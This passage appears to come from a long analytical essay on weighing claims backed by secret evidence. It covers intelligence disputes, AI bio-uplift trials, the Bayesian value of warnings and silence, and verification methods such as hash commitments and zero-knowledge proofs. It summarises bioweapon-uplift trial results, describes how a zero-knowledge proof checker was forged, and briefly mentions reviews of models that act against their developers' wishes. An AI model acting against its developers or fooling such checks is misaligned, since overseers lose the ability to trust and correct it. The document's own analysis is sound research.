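The administration repeated the charge in 1987, in a report on Soviet compliance with treaties (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*). Some scholars still think the case is open. Katz and Singer (2022), in *Yellow Rain*, point out that people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan described similar attacks and similar symptoms, including vomiting, blistered skin and, in the worst cases, internal bleeding. Bee droppings would not cause those symptoms, although people fleeing a war could have fallen ill or died for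 many other reasons. Meselson considers the allegation discredited, but he took part in the dispute as well as writing about its history, so his verdict is not neutral. Still, nobody has produced the kind of evidence that settled Sverdlovsk, and the physical samples mostly count against the charge.

In a passage reproduced in the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain*, Meselson and Robinson ask future investigators to avoid leading questions and to have an independent laboratory confirm any chemical result. Investigators could have taken both precautions in 1981 without revealing an intelligence source.

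### Iraq

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and at least 100 tons of chemical agents, and that it was still trying to build a nuclear bomb. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, but most of his sources stayed secret.

The claim about mobile laboratories relied mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American officials had barely met him. He later admitted making the story up. The nuclear claim relied partly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while the Energy Department's specialists thought they were better suited to artillery rockets.

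These disagreements were in the classified intelligence estimate of October 2002. The public version, released the same month, dropped many of the qualifications and did not name the agencies that disagreed. The withheld material therefore included the reasons for doubt, and the secret version was no more alarming than the public one.

Inspectors checked some of the claims before the war. UN teams returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. These findings did not persuade the American and British governments. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, so it was easy to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them again.

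After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team of more than a thousand people, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

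### Trials of biological uplift

On AI and biology, outsiders can compare developers' reports about their own models with other researchers' results from similar trials, though the trials differ considerably in what they measure.

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest only the internet. They answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of 10. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

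Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025. It gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the 25% average of those who had only the internet. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans or the full grading scheme.

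The research organisation Active Site ran the most demanding independent trial in 2025 and published it in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, they carried out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. In the same month, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a trial with SecureBio in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest.

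| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Result with a model, compared with internet only | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students | GPT-4, from 2023 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People without weapons expertise | Score for a written plan | 63% compared with 25% | Claude Opus 4, from May 2025 |
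| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% compared with 6.6% | Several, from mid-2025 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate | Several, from 2025 |

The apparent conflict between the laboratory trial and Anthropic's result seems to come mainly from the difference between tasks that people do with their hands and tasks that they do on paper. Scale AI and SecureBio, who were also outsiders, found an even larger effect than Anthropic did. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar result in December 2025, when it found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for one step in virus research. These numbers should not be ranked against each other because the measures differ, but they give no reason to think that Anthropic exaggerated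 its result.

The laboratory result is also less reassuring than its headline. The percentages correspond to 4 successes among 77 people with a model and 5 among 76 without. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a model cutting a novice's chances to about a fifth to nearly tripling them. They do make it unlikely that these models turned most novices into competent virologists. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

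All of these models are old by December 2026 standards. OpenAI's o3, which is from the same generation as the models in the laboratory trial, scored 43.8% on a virology test. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026 on what appears to be the same test. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

Whether the newer models would also have helped Active Site's novices depends on what held the novices back. A model that is better at diagnosing problems from a photograph might help a lot if they could not tell why an experiment had failed, but very little if they lacked practice with the equipment. Scale AI and SecureBio found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so those novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. Newer models that work well with less skilful prompting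 could narrow that gap even if they had no more knowledge of biology.

A trial in a real laboratory takes months to run and analyse, and developers release new models in the meantime. The best evidence about uplift therefore tends to come from models that people have largely stopped using. It can show that a past warning was exaggerated, but not that a warning about a current model is.

### Whether this amounts to a track record

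Four of the cases involved accusations. The trials are not counted here because they measured something instead of testing an accusation. The claim about Sverdlovsk was right in its main point, the claims about Iraq were wrong, the yellow rain claim was not borne out, and the public evidence is against the strongest official claim about Fable 5. If these four were a random sample of all claims based on hidden evidence, one success in four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%.

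These cases are a biased sample, because people remember and investigate the claims that caused controversy. In October 1962 the United States accused the Soviet Union of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and published the photographs. It was right, and hardly anyone lists this as a dispute about secret evidence. A full count would also include smaller AI cases, such as METR's remark that examples withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, and the flaws found by Mythos that others later confirmed. The total also depends on how one groups claims. Powell made dozens of separate claims about Iraq, which could count as one failure or as thirty.

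Three of the four cases involve governments accusing an enemy, and intelligence agencies work from fragments that the other side is trying to hide. A company testing its own model has direct access to it and can repeat the test, so its errors are more likely to come from a badly chosen test or a missing comparison, as with the Fable demonstration that every other model could reproduce.

These cases are more useful for showing where errors came from than how common they are. On Iraq and yellow rain, governments had doubts and negative results in their files that the public did not see. On Sverdlovsk, the secret evidence supported the right answer but was not enough to prove it. The proof came from autopsy slides, victims' addresses and old weather records that American intelligence did not have.

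Meselson's experience shows the risk of treating even a close precedent as a track record. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the collapse of the yellow rain allegation probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk, because the same intelligence agencies had backed both claims. Judging the agencies by their record on a similar claim from the same decade led him to the wrong conclusion.

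## How to weigh a claim that cannot be checked

An outsider who cannot inspect the evidence behind a warning can still estimate how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the warning should change the outsider's mind. The same method works for silence, but silence is harder to interpret because someone who has the evidence may not be free to speak.

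### What one warning is worth

Suppose an outsider's starting estimate, or prior, is a 20% chance that a new model gives serious help with weapons. If it does, there is an 80% chance that people inside the company would warn the public. There is also a 40% chance that they would warn if it doesn't, perhaps because they misread a test, prefer to be cautious or want attention for the product. These numbers are invented.

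Among 1,000 such models, insiders would warn about 160 of the 200 dangerous ones and 320 of the 800 harmless ones. Of those 480 warnings, 160 would be correct, so a warning should raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 33%.

There is a quicker way to do this. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives 2, the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 4, or one chance in three. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, builds a theory of favourable and unfavourable news on this form of Bayes' theorem:

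odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The strength of a warning as evidence depends only on the ratio between its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Insiders who warn a tenth as often, with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04, provide equally strong evidence with each warning. A company that warns about every model has a ratio of 1, so its warnings leave the estimate at 20%. Milgrom calls such news "neutral" because it is equally likely whatever the truth is.

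This limits the argument from motive. A company that warns to attract attention pushes the likelihood ratio of its warnings down towards 1. The ratio would fall below 1 only if the company warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, for example by advertising weak models as frightening and keeping quiet about dangerous ones. That is a much stronger accusation than saying the company likes publicity. Without evidence for it, someone who distrusts a warning should stay close to their prior and shouldn't feel reassured.

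Admissions that embarrass the speaker have high likelihood ratios. If a company would admit to a gap in its safeguards three times in ten when there is one, and would invent a gap once in a thousand times when there isn't, the admission is 300 times as likely when the gap is real. Anthropic's admission that its filters had not covered contractors' conversations is easy to believe for this reason, although it is little evidence of what other companies have not admitted.

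Next, someone with no stake in the matter reads the hidden evidence. She confirms the danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. She therefore confirms 128 of the 160 correct warnings and 32 of the 320 false ones. Of the 160 warnings she confirms in total, 128 are correct, so the chance that the model is dangerous is now 80%. If she declines to confirm, it is 10%.

The reader and the insiders are equally likely to recognise a real danger, with probability 0.8. She moves the estimate further than they do because she raises fewer false alarms.

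The 0.1 must be her error rate on insiders' false alarms, which may be the hardest cases. A badly designed test that misled the insiders will probably mislead her too if she sees only the scores. If she wrongly confirms half of the false warnings, her confirmation raises the estimate to only 44%. Her confirmation is much stronger evidence if she can examine how the test worked or run it again.

### A second reader who only heard the first

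A second expert agrees with the first, but he has only talked to her and has not read the evidence. If he would repeat her conclusion with probability 0.9 whether it was right or wrong, the likelihood ratio for his agreement is 1 and the estimate stays at 80%.

His repeating her conclusion may add a little evidence if he knows her well enough to notice when she is being careless. If he would repeat it with probability 0.9 when she is right and 0.8 when she is wrong, the estimate rises to 82%. If he had read the evidence himself, and made errors as often as she does but independently of hers, the estimate would have risen to 97%.

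Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between these cases, because they trained in the same places and read the same documents. The value of a long list of names depends mainly on how many of the people on it saw the evidence. Apparently, hardly any of the people who signed the open letter about Fable 5 had seen the evidence.

### When silence means the worst

Economists have studied silence mostly among sellers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may withhold it but cannot lie about it.

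If the label on a box of apples is blank, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom gets the same result for a salesman who can hide but not falsify data about his product. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to reveal everything.

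Suppose that each AI model has a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that developers want to look safe. If they all keep quiet, outsiders assume the average risk, 0.5. Any developer whose model is safer than that gains by publishing its risk. The remaining models then average 0.75, so developers whose models fall between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too, which raises the average of the rest to 0.875. This continues until only the developer with the riskiest model is silent, a process economists call unravelling.

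The argument holds only if disclosure has no downside for the holder, the audience can check what is disclosed, nobody lies, and the audience knows the holder has a result. Weapons-relevant findings often fail these conditions. To prove that a model gives useless advice about nerve agents, a developer might have to publish the correct advice next to it. And if the developer has kept the test secret, the audience doesn't know there is a result to disclose.

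Grossman recognises that some true claims are impractical to prove. A doctor would have to give a patient something like a medical education to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. He could easily claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient could not check it. A company's statement that its safeguards are very strong has the same weakness.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a model in which disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as looking 0.2 riskier would. Developers with a risk above 0.6 then stay silent, and outsiders should infer a risk of 0.8 from silence, instead of the 1 they should infer if publishing did no harm.

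The holder of a finding may also keep quiet because it is unsure what its audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers this situation. An AI company faces it when the same result would worry a regulator and impress a defence ministry.

### When the holder may be unable to speak

In Milgrom's model, buyers can tell when the salesman is hiding something. He mentions the case in which they can't, but leaves it for others. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information that they could release without hurting the firm's earnings. As Smith explains, in one of Dye's models some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and hope that outsiders mistake them for managers with no news.

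The same mathematics covers a holder who knows something but is not allowed to disclose it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats the cost of disclosure in Dye's model as randomly either zero or infinite. A legal ban on disclosure is, in practice, an infinite cost.

Keep the assumption that risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and that the holder wants to look safe. Now add a probability q that a gag stops the holder from speaking, whatever the risk is. Let t be the risk that outsiders infer from silence. A holder who is free to speak will publish if the true risk is below t, because publishing then looks better than silence. Two groups therefore stay silent:

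- Gagged holders are a fraction q of all holders, and their average risk is 1/2.
- Free holders with a risk above t are a fraction (1 − q)(1 − t), and their average risk is (1 + t)/2.

If outsiders are reasoning correctly, t equals the average risk of everyone who is silent:

t = [q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and by 2, and then collecting terms, gives

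q(2t − 1) = (1 − q)(1 − t)²

Because 2t − 1 is the same as t² − (1 − t)², this reduces to qt² = (1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t√q = 1 − t, and therefore

t = 1 / (1 + √q)

The more general equation in Bertomeu and colleagues gives the same answer when disclosure is free for everyone who may speak. The share of all holders who stay silent is √q.

| Chance of a gag (q) | Holders who stay silent | Risk to infer from silence |
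|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.59 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

Even a small chance of a legal gag gives cover to many holders who could speak but choose not to. When the law gags one holder in ten, nearly a third of all holders say nothing, and about two-thirds of the silent ones could have spoken. But in this model, silence never lowers the inferred risk below the starting average of 0.5.

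Silence implies a different risk if the holder wants to look dangerous, as critics say AI companies do. The holder then publishes alarming results and hides dull ones, so outsiders should infer a risk of 1 − t from silence, which is 0.24 if the chance of a gag is 10%. If they think the two motives are equally likely, the effects cancel and silence leaves their estimate at 0.5.

Real holders are also more forthcoming than these models assume. Bertomeu and colleagues found that companies' earnings forecasts contain a good deal of bad news, which the classical models rule out. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they delay. If half of the holders who are free to speak would publish any result, good or bad, the risk to infer from silence when q is 0.1 falls from 0.76 to 0.70, because a smaller share of the silent holders are hiding something.

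### General and selective gags

The formula applies to outsiders who do not know whether the holder is under a gag. If they know the holder is under one that covers every result, they should set q to 1. The holder would have been silent whatever the test found, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.5. The instruction to CAISI to pause its public reports looks like a general gag of this kind, at least for American models. So does the rule against commenting on published claims that may contain Restricted Data, which applies to true and false claims alike.

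A gag that covers only alarming results has the opposite effect. Suppose the law forbids publication only when the risk is above 0.8. Everyone below 0.8 publishes to avoid being mistaken for those above it. Only holders above 0.8 then stay silent, and their average risk is 0.9.

Real gags are rarely so exact. If officials suppress 90% of alarming results and 10% of reassuring ones, silence is nine times as likely after an alarming result as after a reassuring one. For the earlier model with a 20% chance of giving serious weapons help, silence would then raise the estimate to 69%. If officials suppress 90% of both, the estimate stays at 20%. An outsider who initially thought these two policies equally likely should estimate 31% after silence.

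A general ban on disclosure can become selective without anyone intending it. If officials start releasing reassuring reports because nobody objects, readers can take any remaining silence as a sign of a worrying result. An agency that wants its silence to reveal nothing must therefore also withhold some results that the public could safely have seen.

### The missing fission papers

In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were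 working on nuclear weapons in secret.

JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. Golovin recalled that the lack of any American response to Flyorov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

The American papers had disappeared because physicists were censoring themselves. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Leo Szilard tried to arrange this in 1939 and failed when a rival group in Paris decided to publish. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and held back the rest.

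This was a selective gag. American journals went on publishing other physics, so a specialist could see what was missing.

The censorship did protect some valuable methods. Enrico Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Secrecy kept this measurement from German scientists, who wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and chose a rare form of hydrogen instead, which they never got enough of. Flyorov could still tell from the same censorship that there was something to hide.

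But no one could tell from the silence what that something was. When Breit's committee began work, there was no American programme to build a bomb, and the government took no part in the censorship. Roosevelt approved further work on the idea in October 1941. Flyorov was right to infer a bomb project in 1942, but someone who drew the same conclusion from much the same kind of evidence in the summer of 1940 would have been wrong.

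Flyorov's letter also pointed to silence in Britain and Germany. Britain had decided to go ahead with a bomb, but Germany essentially decided not to. Scientists in both countries had withheld anything of possible military interest since the war began in September 1939, so their silence was not necessarily about a bomb. The American silence was better evidence of a bomb project because it began while the United States was still neutral.

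Flyorov deserves only part of the credit for the Soviet project. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, says a British report on how to make a bomb reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, this time about German work. The Wilson Center credits both Stalin's scientists and his spies with prompting the small programme that followed.

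Beria had the document, but he distrusted its source and could not judge the physics. Kurchatov, who could, read it that autumn and reported that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. An independent reader's assessment can help even when the source remains doubtful, because a forger would have had to get the physics right.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff that he was drawing on stolen reports, and he gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Anyone who treated his hunches as separate confirmation of those reports would have counted the same evidence twice.

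### Where advocates and sceptics are each right

Safety advocates are right that a warning can be worth acting on without proof. In the example, an imperfect warning from people with a stake in the matter raised the chance of a serious danger to one in three, which is high enough to justify a modest precaution. The advocates are also right that silence can be a bad sign, but a gag on all findings weakens their argument that the public evidence sets a lower bound on the danger.

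The sceptics are right that the same warning leaves the claim twice as likely to be false as true. They are also right to ask about false alarms, because the difference in false-alarm rates made the independent reader so much more valuable than the insiders. But a sceptic who gives a warning no weight is assuming a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and that assumption needs as much evidence as any other ratio would.

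The two sides also disagree about which companies speak up. OpenAI's chief executive described the Mythos announcement as "fear-based marketing", which implies that a company gains by revealing how advanced it is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the opposite case. A laboratory that proves a danger helps defenders prepare, but it also lets a competitor infer that the laboratory may be ahead, and the competitor may speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they warn less often.

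If half of the laboratories with proof of a danger are advanced, and those warn half as often as the others, only a third of the warnings will come from advanced laboratories, even though the public most needs to hear from them. If investors reward frightening announcements enough, the bias could run the other way. Ding's model does not establish which effect is stronger in practice. It also assumes that everyone can verify the warning, but outsiders cannot do so when the evidence is hidden.

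Both sides have reason to want an independent reader. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start from different priors, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of danger is 60%, a sceptic thinks it is 5%, and the reader would report danger with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. The advocate expects the sceptic's estimate to rise to 16% on average, while the sceptic expects the advocate's to fall to 34%. These expectations can't both be right, but both people should agree to the reading, provided they also agree on how reliable the reader is.

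### The numbers nobody has

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the numbers to put into it. The prior is a judgement about how often models of a given kind give serious help with weapons, and it makes a large difference:

| Prior | After the insiders' warning | After the independent reader also confirms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |

Nobody has measured how often insiders warn about harmless models, either. If the true figure were 0.2 instead of 0.4, their warning would raise a 20% prior to 50%. To estimate this rate, a researcher would need a list of models that turned out to be harmless, including those that never made the news, and a record of what insiders had said about each. For biological weapons, it is not clear how anyone would establish that a model had been harmless.

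To interpret silence, outsiders would need to know how likely it is that the holder of a result has been forbidden to discuss it, whether that depends on what the result is, and whether the holder would rather look safe or dangerous. They can read the laws and some of the contracts, but not the unwritten instructions. A company's preference for looking safe or dangerous may also change within months, for example when it stops seeking investors and starts trying to avoid export controls.

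A reader's error rate is easier to measure. A government or company could give her old cases whose answers it knows, without telling her which were false alarms, and count her mistakes.

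## Ways to check a claim without publishing the dangerous part

In the card-trick example, the developer could have let outsiders check its claim without teaching anyone the trick. It could have sealed its score so that nobody could alter it later, or let a trusted magician examine the method in private. Cryptographers, AI companies and biologists have tried arrangements like these on real findings, with mixed success.

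### Sealing a result with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Anyone who has the file can compute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to find two files with the same code. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different code. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

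With a hash commitment, the holder of a document publishes only its code, and reveals the document later. The card-trick developer would do it like this:

1. It writes its result in a file, m: "14 of 20 with the model, 5 of 20 without".
2. It picks a long random number, r, and adds it to the file.
3. It computes c = H(m, r), where H is the hash function, and publishes c somewhere it doesn't control, such as a newspaper.
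4. Months later it publishes m and r, and anyone can compute the code again and compare it with c.

If the codes match, the developer had written that exact file by the day c appeared. The random number r is needed because test results are easy to guess. Each group had 20 people, so only 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of scores are possible. Without r, an outsider who guessed the wording could compute all 441 codes and see which one matched.

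The same procedure works for a threshold. If the developer had committed to "more than ten of the twenty" before the weekend, it could later prove that it had not changed the threshold after seeing the score. The NSA could commit to the threshold in its classified benchmark the same way at almost no risk, since the code reveals nothing until someone opens it.

Publishing a document's hash commits the holder to its contents but is no evidence that they are correct, since a false document can be hashed too. The holder may also never reveal the document. A dishonest holder could commit to both "the model is dangerous" and "the model is safe", then reveal only the one that turned out better. Outsiders therefore need to see how many commitments the holder has made and what happened to each.

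### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic had a practical reason to withhold details when it announced Mythos Preview, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no patch, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of 7,349 hash commitments, one for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in open-source software, and other Claude models found some of them.

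The entry for a software flaw starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows when the model found it and how severe it seems. When the agreed period of secrecy ends, Anthropic names the software and the type of flaw, and anyone can check the published details against the hash. The public records so far include critical flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two libraries that programs use to encrypt internet traffic.

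The ledger is part of a dashboard that counts findings at each stage. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 disclosed findings, 1,862 had passed the firms' review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that review, so some of those may be false alarms.

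The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Heidy Khlaaf had complained in April that Anthropic gave no such figure. The rate should not be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. The firms, which Anthropic engaged, also count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure of impact. Patches exist for about 12% of the disclosed flaws. Some maintainers may be overwhelmed and others may think the flaws unimportant, but the dashboard doesn't show which.

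The hashes can show only that Anthropic had a description of a particular flaw by a particular date. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the hash was listed by the time someone else saved a copy of the page.

A hash also doesn't show how severe a flaw is. Readers have to trust the severity ratings, which come from Claude, the firms and the maintainers. The ledger is incomplete, with fewer than a fifth as many entries as there are candidates, and readers couldn't tell from it if Anthropic had left out a serious flaw. But withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so Anthropic can't commit to everything and quietly drop the failures.

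### Google's secret circuits

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a document has some property without revealing the document. In March 2026, Google used one for an attack method.

The method concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break it. Nobody has built one yet, and the size needed depends on how efficient the attack is. Researchers write the attack as a "circuit", a sequence of elementary operations, and measure its efficiency by counting the qubits (the machine's memory) and Toffoli gates it needs. Toffoli gates are a resource-intensive type of operation that largely determines the running time.

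In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) describes how, while working at Google, he found a way to carry out quantum attacks on cryptography with a tenth of the computing resources. He had published similar improvements before, since defenders need to know what resources an attack requires. This time, others objected that if large quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resource requirements with a proof that the circuits existed, and to keep the circuits secret.

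Google announced the result on 31 March. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could break a key in a few minutes. They had consulted the US government. They wanted the claim to be checkable because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so even an unsupported rumour of an attack can do damage.

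Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the proof worked. Google published a program that reads a circuit, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates. It then ran the program on its secret circuit inside special software that produces a proof of what the program did. Anyone can check the proof, but they learn only that the circuit passed and stayed within the stated limits. In a simpler example from the article, a program adds two secret numbers and publicly outputs 5. The proof confirms the sum without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

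Testing on random inputs gives strong evidence that a circuit works. If a circuit fails on a fraction f of all inputs, its chance of passing every test is

(1 − f)^9024

For a circuit that fails once in a thousand times, this is about 1 in 8,300.

However, the proof covered less than the headline because it concerned only one step, called a point addition, which the full attack repeats 28 times. The estimate of a few minutes also relied on assumptions about future hardware, which no proof about a circuit can confirm.

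### A forged proof and an open copy

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that beat Google's on every measure by exploiting mistakes in Google's program, not by finding a better circuit. One mistake let the company label operations so that the program ran them without counting them. Another let it erase qubits in a way that quantum computing doesn't allow. Its circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but the program counted none. Google's software accepted the proof, and nothing in the cryptography distinguished it from an honest one.

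The cryptography had worked, since the program really had run and produced that output, but the output no longer meant what readers would think it meant. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims survived. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than removing it. It could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it. A proof about a secret AI test would need the same openness about the grading software.

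The secret lasted about two months. By 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had published his own circuits, which needed nearly the same resources. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the two sets of circuits. The table also includes the forgery.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | What outsiders could check |
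|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used | Forged zero-knowledge proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | The circuit itself |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | The circuit itself |

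Schrottenloher got the key idea from an earlier paper by the Google team, which explained a more efficient way to multiply in a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is the part of a point addition that uses the most computing resources. Gidney knew that anyone who read the team's earlier papers could work out the secret, and he had not expected it to last the year.

He now thinks the experiment was a mistake and writes that "we should just publish openly." His reasons would apply even without the earlier paper. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing this could increase the number of people working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, which is Bostrom's point about the atomic bomb. The proof also reveals who has the secret, so a criminal or a spy would know whom to threaten.

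That conclusion may be too broad. Two months of secrecy would be long enough to patch a web browser, but it gave defenders almost nothing here, because Google's target for replacing its vulnerable cryptography is 2029. Even when a patch is available, Trail of Bits points out that a proof can persuade people to install it but doesn't replace publishing the details afterwards, because defenders use those details too.

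### Why the method doesn't suit a claim about pathogens

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone knows a secret input w for which a public program C gives a stated output y:

C(w) = y

This works well for a quantum circuit because the circuit is a digital file and a program can check whether it gives the right answers. It also works for an attack on software, since a program can run the attack and check whether it succeeds.

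This kind of proof doesn't work for the claim "This model helps novices make a pathogen", because the evidence is about people in a laboratory. A developer that had run a trial could prove, without revealing its spreadsheet of results, that the spreadsheet lists 14 successes in one group and 5 in the other, but not that the participants existed, that they were novices, or that what they made would have worked. The proof would be just as valid if the developer had invented the spreadsheet. An independent laboratory could run the trial and digitally sign the data, but outsiders would then have to trust the laboratory, and it could simply publish the two numbers instead.

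A developer might come closer by committing to its model's parameters with a hash, then proving that this exact model got a certain score on a secret set of questions. The score still wouldn't measure uplift, which is how much the model helps someone build a weapon. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also think that such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

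The method also works better for alarming claims than for reassuring ones. A developer can prove a single successful attack, but to prove that its model is incapable of one, it would have to cover every way of prompting the model, which no list of failed attempts does.

### Reviewers who read what the public can't

A person can sometimes check a claim that no program can. The evaluation group METR, for example, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its reviews cover models that act against their developers' wishes or speed up AI research. A company could use the same arrangement for weapons tests.

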